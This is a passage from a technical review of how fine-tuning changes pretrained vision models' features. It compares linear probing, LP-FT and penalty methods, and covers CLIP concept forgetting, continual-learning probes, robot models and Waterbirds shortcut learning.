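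Higher overall accuracy doesn't fully explain LP-FT's advantage on STL. Kumar and colleagues compared checkpoints from the two methods that had the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, 97.2%. On STL, the LP-FT checkpoint scored 90.2% and the fully fine-tuned one scored 81.8%.

### Does feature distortion explain the gap?

Overfitting from fine-tuning for too long explains some of the gap on particular datasets but little of the average gap. The theorem rules out this explanation only for the linear model. To test it on real networks, Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate for fine-tuning by out-of-distribution accuracy, which nobody could do in practice. They chose the penalty for linear probing the same way. Average accuracy rose to 61.3% for fine-tuning and 67.1% for linear probing. The lead changed only on FMoW, where fine-tuning reached 40.2% and linear probing 37.1%, and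 the uncertainty on the fine-tuning figure is about as large as that difference. On STL the gap shrank to about half a point.

The theory also requires good pretrained features. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with a MoCo-v1 checkpoint that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet. Fine-tuning was now more accurate than linear probing out-of-distribution (71% to 66%) as well as in-distribution (96% to 92%). Compared with MoCo-v2, linear probing lost 16 points out-of-distribution and fine-tuning lost 7. This agrees with the theory, but many other explanations would predict it too. Linear probing can't change the features, so poor features will hurt it more than fine-tuning, whatever fine-tuning does to them.

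A more specific prediction is that fine-tuning moves the features of in-distribution images further than those of out-of-distribution images. Kumar and colleagues tested this with their Euclidean distance, averaged over held-out images:

| Training set | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution relative to in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 0.0188 | 0.0167 | 89% |
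| Entity-30 | 0.0305 | 0.0260 | 85% |
| DomainNet | 2.08 | 1.60 | 77% |
| FMoW | 0.0487 | 0.0562 | 115% |

On Living-17, features of unseen kinds of animal moved about 11% less than features of familiar kinds. The uncertainty is about 0.0001, so the difference is real. Fine-tuning a deep network should move the features of unfamiliar images somewhat, since they resemble familiar ones, as a polar bear resembles a black bear. But a difference this small is weak evidence that uneven movement causes the errors. On FMoW, the out-of-distribution features moved further than the in-distribution ones, the opposite of the prediction, yet linear probing was still 4.6 points ahead of full fine-tuning in the main comparison.

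The distances were much smaller for LP-FT. On Living-17 they were 0.0011 in-distribution and 0.0009 out-of-distribution, nearly 20 times smaller than for full fine-tuning. On the other training sets, the in-distribution reduction ranged from about 9 times on FMoW to over 1,000 times on DomainNet. These results strongly support the theory's claim that an untrained head forces the backbone to move, but they support its claim about uneven movement less strongly, since LP-FT reduces movement everywhere.

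Learning rates complicate the comparison a little, because LP-FT reached its best validation accuracy at lower rates than full fine-tuning. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues searched a range ten times lower for LP-FT. Some of the reduction in movement may come directly from the smaller steps. But the good head makes such small steps sufficient, so the two causes are hard to separate.

### Lost features or a poor head

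A fine-tuned model may fail on polar bears because its backbone no longer separates them from other animals, or because its head has the wrong weights for them. The linear probing results don't show which explanation is right, because those heads were trained on the *pretrained* backbone. The test for feature loss is to freeze the *fine-tuned* backbone, fit a new head on labelled images that include the unfamiliar source, and measure the head's accuracy on held-out images from that source.

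Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran this test on different datasets, which they took from DomainBed. In this benchmark, a model trains on images from several sources, called domains, and is then tested on a domain that was not in its training data. The domains of one dataset might be photographs, sketches and paintings of the same objects.

1. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the training domains in the ordinary way.
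2. They froze the backbone and fitted a logistic regression to labelled images from all the domains, including the test domain. They called this "cheating", because those labels are supposed to be unavailable. The test images themselves played no part in the fitting.
3. For comparison, they trained an entire network on all the domains, which shows what is possible when the backbone can adapt to the test domain too.

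The new head improved on the best existing methods by about 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to the network trained on everything, though it fell about 5 points short on a few domains. The backbone was never trained on the test domain but still held nearly all the information a linear classifier needed there, so most of the failure on these datasets came from the head.

With thousands of features, a linear classifier trained on the right labels might do well on almost any backbone. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked this by fitting the same kind of head to the pretrained features, and it did not reliably do well. Fine-tuning had therefore made the categories easier for a linear classifier to distinguish in a domain not used in fine-tuning.

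This result is compatible with feature distortion, though the two may look like opposites. Kumar and colleagues chose backbones that already suited the task, and they also found that fine-tuning improves out-of-distribution performance when the pretrained features are weaker. They trained each model on a single source, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned on several domains at once, which puts some pressure on the backbone to learn features that work across domains. A backbone's features can also become more readable overall while shifting in ways that make the old head unreliable.

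The DomainBed result may not hold for the ten shifts. We also can't use it to estimate how much of the 24-point gap on DomainNet a new head would recover, because Rosenfeld and colleagues started from a different backbone and trained on more domains. They also trained their new head on the training and test domains together, so it could have used different features for different domains. Its accuracy therefore shows that the categories can be read from the features, but not that the same features identify a dog in a sketch and in a photograph. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that a sufficient representation need not contain meaningful features.

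Finding the better head without the target labels is much harder. Rosenfeld and colleagues' method, DARE, rescales the features of each training domain to have the same mean and covariance, then fits one head to all of them. For a new domain, it uses an average of the training domains' rescalings. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, this raised average accuracy from about 66% to 69% with the same frozen features. On another dataset, VLCS, average accuracy hardly changed. These gains are small compared with the 10 to 15 points available with target labels. A feature that a linear probe can recover may therefore still be of limited help to someone who has no labels from the new domain.

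### Later tests of LP-FT

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, repeated the comparison on three of the training sets, with the same types of backbone. Linear probing led by more on DomainNet and Living-17 than Kumar and colleagues had found. It scored 80.1% out-of-distribution on DomainNet, against 45.2% for full fine-tuning, and 81.2% on Living-17, against 71.7%. On STL, however, fine-tuning led by 85.5% to 81.9%. Kumar and colleagues had found linear probing 2.7 points ahead there, so a gap of that size can evidently change sign with the details of training.

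Trivedi and colleagues measured feature change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among images before and after fine-tuning. They consider it a better measure of distortion than Euclidean distance. Unlike the distance, its usual linear form ignores rotations of the feature space. A value of 1 means no change by this measure. These are their values for in-distribution images:

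| Training set | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 0.785 | 0.989 |
| DomainNet | 0.609 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.683 | 0.785 |

LP-FT again changes the features less than full fine-tuning does, but its effect on CIFAR-10 is about as large as that of full fine-tuning on Living-17. Kumar and colleagues, using Euclidean distance, had found that LP-FT reduced the change 30-fold on CIFAR-10. Each team trained its own models, so some of the disagreement may come from the training runs rather than the measures. LP-FT preserves the backbone only under some training settings. Trivedi and colleagues had to use very low learning rates and freeze the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations, to get acceptable results from it on Living-17 and DomainNet.

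The main question was whether LP-FT also improves other properties that matter for safety. LP-FT had the best average rank across all measures and ranked first for accuracy on ordinary, out-of-distribution and artificially corrupted images. Full fine-tuning ranked higher for resistance to adversarial changes and for the reliability of its confidence out-of-distribution. On CIFAR-10, where the backbone had to change most, full fine-tuning was clearly better on several measures. It correctly classified 74.3% of images with common corruptions, against 69.2% for LP-FT. It also separated anomalous images from normal ones perfectly, while LP-FT scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

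Trivedi and colleagues think *simplicity bias* explains part of this, meaning the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. They tested it with images that join a CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit. The picture defines the label, and in training the digit agreed with it 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. For the out-of-distribution test they replaced the CIFAR-10 pictures with STL pictures and paired them with digits at random:

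| Agreement in training | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1% | 60.2% | 84.2% |
| 99% | 78.6% | 36.3% | 78.1% |
| 100% | 77.0% | 27.0% | 75.5% |

The fully fine-tuned models had learned the digit as a shortcut. They scored about 98% or higher on STL pictures when the digits still matched. LP-FT models relied on the shortcut far less, and at 95% agreement they scored 5 points higher than linear probing. At 99% and 100% agreement, the fine-tuning stage of LP-FT made the models slightly worse than linear probing alone.

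The linear theory doesn't cover cases like this, where a model can use either of two features. A good initial head already classifies using the picture, so using the digit as well would reduce the error less. But the accuracies were measured with the models' own heads, so they don't show whether the backbone behind the 27% score has lost the picture information or still contains it but the head doesn't use it.

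Because LP-FT depends heavily on its first stage, Trivedi and colleagues also tried making that stage harder, such as by training the head on features with small adversarial changes. On the digit images, the modified versions gained at least 2 points over ordinary LP-FT when the digits were random. On real images, the benefit depended on the dataset. The adversarial version raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 86.8% to 89.0% on CIFAR-10 but gave no useful improvement on Living-17.

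In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025) tested LP-FT from a different starting point, a global model trained by federated learning. In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their data. Each client can then fine-tune a copy on its own images, but this can make the copy worse on the other clients' images, which served as the out-of-distribution test. Most of the models were convolutional networks.

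| Dataset | Own images: full fine-tuning | Own images: LP-FT | Other clients' images: full fine-tuning | Other clients' images: LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 64.9% | 68.5% | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| Digit5 | 91.2% | 91.2% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| CelebA | 90.6% | 93.2% | 73.8% | 83.3% |
| CheXpert | 76.2% | 77.6% | 76.3% | 77.5% |

LP-FT lost much less on other clients' images, except on the chest X-rays of CheXpert, where all the methods scored about the same. The global model already has a working head, so a random head can't be the only reason full fine-tuning damages it. The head fits the average client but still has to change for each individual client. LP-FT makes that change first, with the backbone frozen. A competing method that penalises large changes to the weights did nearly as well, scoring 56.1% on other clients' images for DomainNet and 81.4% for Digit5. Much of the benefit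 may therefore come from limiting how much the model changes.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether LP-FT does well only because it fits the clients' images less closely. On Digit5, they held the training loss of both methods near a fixed value by reversing the gradient whenever the loss fell below it. At each of three values, LP-FT was more accurate on the other clients' images. On DomainNet, accuracy on those images dropped more when the features moved more. This is a correlation across training runs, but it is consistent with the distortion explanation.

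Boursier and Flammarion (2026) raise a more serious challenge in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, concluding that LP-FT "only delays feature distortion". In their simulated task, the true rule is a sum of $m+1$ nonlinear features. Pretraining has found $m$ of them exactly, and fine-tuning has to discover the last one. Kumar and colleagues' proof that LP-FT preserves perfect pretrained features doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the task needs no other features.

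When the pretrained backbone lacks one feature, the best linear head partly compensates by giving the $m$ known features slightly wrong weights. Once full fine-tuning begins to learn the missing feature, those weights have to be corrected. The backbone and head now train at the same speed, so the known features change too. Starting from the probed head therefore delays this change until the new feature starts to emerge.

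In their simulation, Boursier and Flammarion used 20 known features, inputs of 500 dimensions and 4,000 training examples. LP-FT did well for the first epochs, then its test error rose. To measure distortion, they refitted the head and checked how well it could still reproduce the pretraining task, which is a stricter test for feature loss than Euclidean distance. By this measure, LP-FT eventually caused about as much distortion as full fine-tuning. Training the head much faster than the backbone throughout, the "two-timescale" method of the title, caused almost no distortion and learned the new feature, though it needed more epochs. Penalising changes to the backbone's weights did the same.

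Kumar and colleagues had tried similar remedies on Living-17, where LP-FT did best. It reached 82.6% out-of-distribution accuracy, compared with 80.4% for fine-tuning with a head that learned ten times faster, 80.0% for penalising changes to the backbone, and 77.7% for plain fine-tuning. Living-17 needs few features that an ImageNet backbone lacks, whereas Boursier and Flammarion built their task around a missing feature. In their theoretical limit, the head also adjusts instantly, which is much faster than the tenfold rate tested on Living-17. Their simulation shows that LP-FT can fail to preserve features, but it contains no images, so it doesn't show how often this happens in vision models. With low learning rates and early stopping, the vision experiments may have ended before the delayed distortion appeared.

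### Better and newer backbones

Kumar and colleagues expected the gap between linear probing and fine-tuning to grow as pretraining improves. Their own results on Living-17 allow a rough check, since they used four different backbones there. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracies:

| Backbone | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | Lead of linear probing over full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
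| ResNet-50, MoCo-v1 | 66% | 71% | not reported | −5 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 82.6% | +4.4 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 78.6% | 67.3% | 77.0% | +11.3 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 87.6% | 81.5% | 86.1% | +6.1 |

Fine-tuning beats linear probing only on the weakest backbone, as expected, but the gap between them does not grow steadily with backbone quality. The best backbone, ViT-B/16, has a smaller gap than the CLIP ResNet-50, whose features are less accurate under linear probing than those of MoCo-v2. When Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point on out-of-distribution images, the gap for ViT-B/16 shrank further, to 88.3% for linear probing against 84.4% for fine-tuning. On both CLIP backbones, LP-FT recovered most of the accuracy lost under fine-tuning but stayed slightly below linear probing in the main comparison.

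None of the later tests compares linear probing with full fine-tuning on DINOv3 or SigLIP, two newer families of pretrained vision models, or on the larger versions of CLIP. Trivedi and colleagues used the same generation of ResNet-50 backbones, Chen and colleagues mainly used convolutional networks, and Boursier and Flammarion used a two-layer simulation. Better features should help linear probing, but a stronger backbone may also need smaller changes during fine-tuning, which would protect the features and narrow the gap. The 7-point gap was measured with the backbones and training settings of 2022, and the four results on Living-17 are too irregular to predict its size on a newer model.

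## CLIP and sequentially trained models: probing for abilities the new task did not need

Classifying satellite images does not require telling car models apart. The most direct way to test whether a vision model keeps that ability after fine-tuning on satellite images is to fit a linear probe for car models before fine-tuning and another afterward. The experiments on the ten distribution shifts could not test this because they used the same categories as the fine-tuning.

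### The probe difference

Let $D$ be a dataset that plays no part in fine-tuning, and let $\mathcal{A}(g, D)$ be the test accuracy of a linear probe fitted to features $g$ on the training images of $D$. With $B_0$ and $B$ as the backbone's weights before and after fine-tuning, the probe difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{LP}}(D) = \mathcal{A}(g_B, D) - \mathcal{A}(g_{B_0}, D).$$

In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) use linear probes to measure what they call "concept forgetting". In one experiment, a probe on the pretrained CLIP backbone distinguished 196 models of car with 80.80% accuracy. After they fine-tuned CLIP on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of 10 kinds of landscape, a new probe for the cars scored 72.95%. The change in probe accuracy, $\Delta_{\text{LP}}$, was therefore −7.85 points.

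CLIP can also classify images without any new training. Its text encoder turns each class name into a vector, and these vectors serve as the head's weights. This is *zero-shot* classification. After fine-tuning, however, the backbone's features may no longer line up with the text vectors, so zero-shot accuracy can drop even if the classes are still easy to separate. A refitted probe avoids that problem. These are the changes in both scores after ordinary full fine-tuning on EuroSAT:

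| Dataset | Probe accuracy before | Change in probe accuracy | Change in zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 80.8% | −7.9 | −12.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | −5.3 | −18.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.6% | −9.8 | −24.6 |
| DTD (textures) | 72.1% | −5.9 | −7.1 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 86.7% | −8.4 | −6.4 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.7% | −1.3 | −7.8 |
| RESISC45 (aerial and satellite scenes) | 91.9% | −2.2 | −28.4 |
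| SVHN (house numbers) | 65.5% | −5.1 | −14.2 |

On average, zero-shot accuracy fell by 14.9 points and probe accuracy by 5.7. The difference is largest on RESISC45, where the zero-shot classifier lost 28 points but a new head could recover nearly all of them. On traffic signs the probe lost more than the zero-shot classifier, which can happen if the zero-shot classifier was already poor. Small changes in accuracy near 100% can also be misleading. On MNIST, for example, the probe's error doubled from about 1.35% to 2.7%.

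### Ten fine-tuning tasks

Mukhoti and colleagues repeated this with six existing fine-tuning methods on ten datasets, the nine above and ImageNet. Their main model was CLIP with a ViT-B/32 backbone. Ordinary full fine-tuning initialized the head from the text vectors, while LP-FT started with a head trained as a linear probe. Two more methods combined each of these with L2SP, which penalizes the squared distance between the backbone's new and pretrained weights. The last two, FLYP and a variant of it, also trained the text encoder.

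The table gives the average probe difference on the other datasets. The last column is for LDIFS, a seventh method, which Mukhoti and colleagues designed. Both penalty methods in the table start from a head trained by linear probing.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | L2SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | −1.6 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.6 | −0.8 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
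| CIFAR-100 | −1.0 | −0.1 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| DTD | −3.0 | −1.8 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| EuroSAT | −5.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| GTSRB | −5.9 | −0.9 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| MNIST | −8.8 | −6.0 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| RESISC45 | −3.8 | −2.3 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| SVHN | −11.1 | −8.7 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

Full fine-tuning reduced the average in every row. The losses were largest after fine-tuning on digits and smallest after fine-tuning on varied photographs of objects. LP-FT lost less in every row, an average of 2.6 points compared with 4.4 for full fine-tuning, which fits the linear theory, in which a better initial head protects the features. The text vectors are a better starting head than a random one, but not always by much. On EuroSAT, zero-shot accuracy rose by 52 points during full fine-tuning, so the initial head must have been wrong on more than half of the images.

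Each entry comes from a single training run, so an average within about a point of zero is hard to distinguish from no change. The averages also combine large gains and losses. After full fine-tuning on traffic signs, probe accuracy fell by 19.8 points to 59.8% on CIFAR-100 but rose by 16.8 points on house numbers, presumably because speed-limit signs contain digits. LP-FT's average change of −0.9 points on this task includes an 18-point gain on house numbers. Without house numbers, LP-FT lost 3.7 points on average and full fine-tuning lost 9.1.

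For the same reason, the measured damage from fine-tuning depends on which abilities the probe datasets test. For ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues left out CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes ImageNet covers, and averaged over the remaining seven datasets. When they also left out Cars and MNIST, full fine-tuning's average loss rose from 1.3 points to 3.0. The probes for Cars and MNIST must therefore have gained about 6 points in total.

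The second comparison covered other backbones too, all fine-tuned on ImageNet and probed on the same five datasets:

| Pretrained model | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14) | −2.9 | −2.3 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14, ViT-L/14) | −2.7 | −1.9 |
| MAE (ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16) | −5.1 | −4.3 |

DINOv2 and MAE learned from images without text, so their heads started from random weights. Within each family, larger models lost less. MAE lost the most, but Mukhoti and colleagues point out that it also had by far the smallest pretraining set. They could not separate the effect of the set's size from that of the training method.

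### A penalty on changing the features

L2SP keeps the backbone's weights near their pretrained values, but the weights are only a rough guide to what a network computes. Two very different sets of weights can produce similar features. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore penalise changes to the features themselves. LDIFS adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \Phi_{B}(x_i) - \Phi_{B_0}(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

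Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the fine-tuning images, and $\Phi(x)$ joins the features from five points inside the network, each scaled to length 1. For ViT-B/32, $\Phi(x)$ contains 192,000 numbers. Mukhoti and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on validation images from the new task, and $\lambda = 10$ generally worked best.

With LDIFS and a probed head, the average probe difference was positive for eight of the ten fine-tuning tasks. After EuroSAT, the probe for cars scored 81.3%, slightly above its pretrained level. The penalty reduced accuracy on the new task only slightly. Accuracy on traffic signs was 97.8%, compared with 98.5% for full fine-tuning and 95.0% for L2SP.

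A penalty computed only on satellite images can also preserve features of cars. In the two-layer linear model, the penalty would be enough because only the features of the training directions can change, and it holds those in place. CLIP isn't linear, but after fine-tuning on EuroSAT with LDIFS, its features for CIFAR and traffic-sign images also stayed close to their pretrained values. A version that penalised changes only at the last layer worked much less well.

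LDIFS is stricter than it needs to be just to keep features readable, since it also penalises harmless rotations. The results show that holding features in place is sufficient to keep these abilities readable, but not that the abilities are lost because features move.

Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights after training, a method called Wise-FT, also helped. For full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, it reduced the average loss on five other datasets from 5.6 points to 1.2. The reduction was smaller after fine-tuning on SVHN, from 11.0 points to 7.2.

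Mukhoti and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on three tasks in a row: house numbers, CIFAR-10 and aerial scenes. They measured changes against the best probe score of any earlier model in the sequence. By the end, full fine-tuning had lost 7.1 points on house numbers and 5.1 on six datasets outside the sequence, while LDIFS had lost 0.4 on house numbers and gained 0.1 on the other six. Retraining the model at each step on the data of all tasks so far kept the house-numbers score at its best level, but the score on the six outside datasets still fell by 4.7 points. Rehearsing old tasks evidently does not protect abilities that none of those tasks requires.

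### Forgetting in the head and in the backbone

Such sequences are the usual subject of *continual learning*, the study of networks that train on one task after another. Researchers have long known that a network's accuracy on an old task collapses once the network trains on a new one, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, asked how much of the collapse happens in the backbone. An old head can fail merely because training rearranged the features, so they fitted a new probe to the old task's training data at each stage of the sequence.

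In the simplest test, a ResNet learned half of CIFAR-10 and then the other half. Its accuracy on the first half fell from about 85% to 63.6%. A new probe on the last block of layers scored 80.1%, compared with 85.8% before the second task, so a new head could recover about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Probes on the first two blocks improved slightly. In an earlier study of the same setup, CKA similarity between the last block's features before and after the second task was only 0.22, so by that measure the features had changed greatly, even though most of the information was still readable.

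A longer test split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes. Right after learning the first task, the networks classified its test images with about 82–83% accuracy. After all ten tasks, they scored as follows on the first one:

| Training method | Model's own head | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, ResNet-18 | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning, four times as wide | 21.2% | 70.5% |
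| Learning without Forgetting | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Replay of stored images | 61.3% | 76.0% |

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes to the model's outputs for old tasks, and replay mixes stored images from old tasks into the new training data. Replay beats plain fine-tuning by 40 points when measured with the model's own head, but by only 11 with the new probe. The extra width seems not to help when measured with the model's own head, but it adds nearly 6 points with the new probe.

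In their experiment closest to ordinary fine-tuning, Davari and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and then trained it on indoor scenes, birds and flowers. The model's own accuracy on ImageNet dropped sharply, but the accuracy of new probes dropped much less. They concluded that plain fine-tuning often causes only minimal forgetting in the features.

### The level before learning

That conclusion depends on where one starts counting. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, note that a probe can often classify a task's images fairly well before the network has trained on that task. The head has no such advantage, because it starts from chance. Hess and colleagues therefore divide the accuracy that was lost by the accuracy that training on the task had gained:

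$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{later}}}{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}} .$$

The three scores are those from just before the task, just after it, and some tasks later. Suppose a task has five classes, so that chance is 20%. With invented but typical numbers, the two ways of counting look like this:

| | Before the task | Just after | Later | Points lost | Share of the gain lost |
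|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own head | 20% | 85% | 22% | 63 | 97% |
| New probe | 72% | 86% | 73% | 13 | 93% |

The backbone lost far fewer points than the head (13 against 63), but both lost nearly everything the task had taught the network. The probe's later score was 73%, compared with 72% before the network was trained on the task.

Hess and colleagues tested this on MiniImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes that they divided into 20 tasks. They trained a ResNet-18 on 19 of the tasks in turn and repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the classes. Relative forgetting was clearly lower in the features than at the output for the first few tasks in the sequence, but about as high for later tasks.

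A possible explanation for the exception is that the network learns general features from early tasks and learns them again from later ones. To check this, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. Right after the sixth task, the probe for that task scored 13.2 points higher on the network that had learned it than on the one that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence, the advantage was 1.0 point, with a standard error of 1.0. For the first task, the advantage fell from 23.4 points to 0.1. So the apparent memory of the first task was information that a network could also learn from the other tasks. This comparison is stronger evidence than the ratio alone because it distinguishes keeping a feature from learning it again.

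Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues reproduced the main result on CIFAR-100 in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025). The probe's accuracy on the fifth task quickly fell back to where it was before the network learned that task. The same happened on unusual training images that a network can normally classify only by memorising them.

The two teams' measurements are compatible but suit different purposes. Someone who wants to reuse an old backbone with a new head cares about its accuracy, which Davari and colleagues show often remains high. Someone who wants to know whether a particular feature survived later training also needs the accuracy from before that training, and on this question Hess and colleagues have the better argument.

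They also show that losing these features hurts performance on other tasks. They saved a copy of the network after every task and fitted a probe to the combined features of all the copies. On a task outside the sequence, this probe scored 36.5 points above a probe on an untrained network, compared with 24.9 points for a probe on the final network alone. The combined features have more dimensions, which helps a linear classifier, but most of the advantage remained after the team reduced them to the original number.

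### What counts as "before" for a pretrained model

In these experiments, even plain fine-tuning improved probe accuracy on a task that the network never trained on, whereas fine-tuning CLIP usually reduced it. The starting point explains the difference, because a random network has few useful features to lose and almost any training on photographs will add some. When Hess and colleagues started from ImageNet weights instead, probe accuracy was high at first and fell quickly during sequential training. They suggest that no single small task could teach the network those features again. ImageNet contains the MiniImageNet classes, so the pretraining fitted the later tasks unusually well.

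For a pretrained model, the probe difference subtracts the score before fine-tuning. That score corresponds to the "just after" score in the formula of Hess and colleagues, since the model learned the feature in pretraining, if at all. Their "before" score would come from the same network with no training. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe on an untrained network read MNIST digits with 90% accuracy and car models with 1%. The 1.3 points that CLIP lost on MNIST after fine-tuning on EuroSAT would then be 15% of what pretraining had added, and the 7.9 points it lost on cars would be only 10%, so the relative loss would be larger on MNIST even though CLIP lost more points on cars.

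Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, look for a theory of the losses that Davari and colleagues measured. Probe accuracy is hard to analyse mathematically, so they ask instead how closely a linear map can turn the new features back into the old ones:

$$\min_{T}\; \max_{x}\; \lVert h_{\text{old}}(x) - T\, h_{\text{new}}(x)\rVert .$$

If this worst-case error is small, any linear classifier on the old features has a near equivalent on the new ones, so little is lost. Rotating the new features can change their Euclidean distance from the old ones, but it doesn't change this error. A large error doesn't prove that a particular feature is lost, because the mismatch may lie in directions the probe never used. Kim and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error for networks with ReLU layers. The bound rises as the network learns more tasks and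 then levels off, sooner in deeper layers and later in wider networks. This agrees with the small losses that Davari and colleagues found in early blocks and in wide networks, although an upper bound can't show that a loss will occur.

### Robot models

The new task is very different for vision-language-action models, which start as models that answer questions about images and are then trained further to output robot movements. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) compared one such model, OpenVLA, with PrismaticVLM, the model it was built from.

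Kachaev and colleagues designed eight tasks in which a simulated robot arm has to put a carrot on the board that matches an instruction, such as a blue shape, an odd number or a particular traffic sign. The movement is always easy, so failures should mostly come from not recognising the picture. PrismaticVLM can't move the arm, so it instead answered questions about whether the named board was present and where. OpenVLA did much worse than PrismaticVLM in nearly every category, especially on traffic signs, arrows, public-information signs and weather symbols. Colour was the only category in which it did about as well. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that colour is directly useful for controlling a robot, while the other categories are missing from the robot's training data.

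We would expect this pattern if fine-tuning preserves what the new task needs. But one model answered in words, while OpenVLA had to answer by moving an arm. OpenVLA may still recognise a traffic sign internally but fail to connect it to a movement, just as CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on aerial scenes fell by 28 points while its features remained readable.

Kachaev and colleagues therefore also examined the models' internal vectors. They asked each model whether an image contained a cup, a bottle or a knife, took the vector for the object's name, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together. The three objects formed separate clusters in PrismaticVLM but overlapped in OpenVLA. This suggests that the change affects the features themselves. However, the overlap is weaker evidence of feature loss than a drop in probe accuracy,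 because classes that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may still be linearly separable in the original vectors, which have thousands of dimensions.

Their remedy resembles LDIFS, but it ties the robot model's visual features to those of a separate, general-purpose vision model instead of the robot model's own earlier features. In simulated tests with unfamiliar objects and scenes, it improved success rates by up to 10% relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

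## Waterbirds: bird features that remain readable in a model that follows the background

Fine-tuning on Waterbirds trains a model to recognise birds, whereas fine-tuning CLIP on satellite images did not train it to recognise cars. But the background predicts the Waterbirds label almost as well as the bird does. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the unusual background, and 56 of those show waterbirds on land. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on these images in the usual way is much less accurate on its worst group than on average. Either its backbone no longer represents the bird well, or its head gives the background too much weight.

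### Removing the background

Kirichenko and colleagues made their own versions of the training set, in which background and label agreed on 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. At 100% there are no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water at all. A fourth version showed the birds on plain grey. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each version and tested it on ordinary images and on the same birds against grey. These are the worst-group accuracies:

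| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% agreement | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% agreement | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% agreement | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The model trained at 100% agreement misclassified most images in its worst group, yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as a model trained only on such images. These scores come from the models' own heads, not from probes, so the models do use the bird in their predictions, at least when there is no background scene to interfere.

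Kirichenko and colleagues found that a model's score for a full image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. For example, if a mallard on a grey background scores +2, where positive means waterbird, and an empty bamboo forest scores −3, the same mallard in that forest would score about −1, and the model would classify it as a landbird.

The model in the last row of the table was trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned that water goes with waterbirds. Yet it scored only 75.2% on ordinary images, about the same as the model trained at 95% agreement. Real backgrounds evidently lower the accuracy of a head trained without them. A worst-group accuracy of around 75% is therefore not enough to show that a model learned the shortcut from skewed data, but the drop to 38.4% is much stronger evidence.

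Backgrounds don't seem to have a special advantage over birds either. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that the models had to name the background and the bird was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% for the model trained with 95% agreement between bird and background, and 36.1% for the model trained with 100% agreement. With the birds removed from the images, it rose to about 93% for both models.

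*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports a smaller effect for a different kind of classifier. On 1,000 test images, worst-group accuracy was 70.5% with the full image, 78.1% with the background masked and 30.3% with the bird masked. The masks came from image segments that the model had selected, so they may have cut off parts of the birds or left some background.

### Deep feature reweighting

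Masking requires an outline of every bird, and it tests only the head the model already has. Kirichenko and colleagues' *deep feature reweighting* (DFR) leaves the images as they are and replaces the head:

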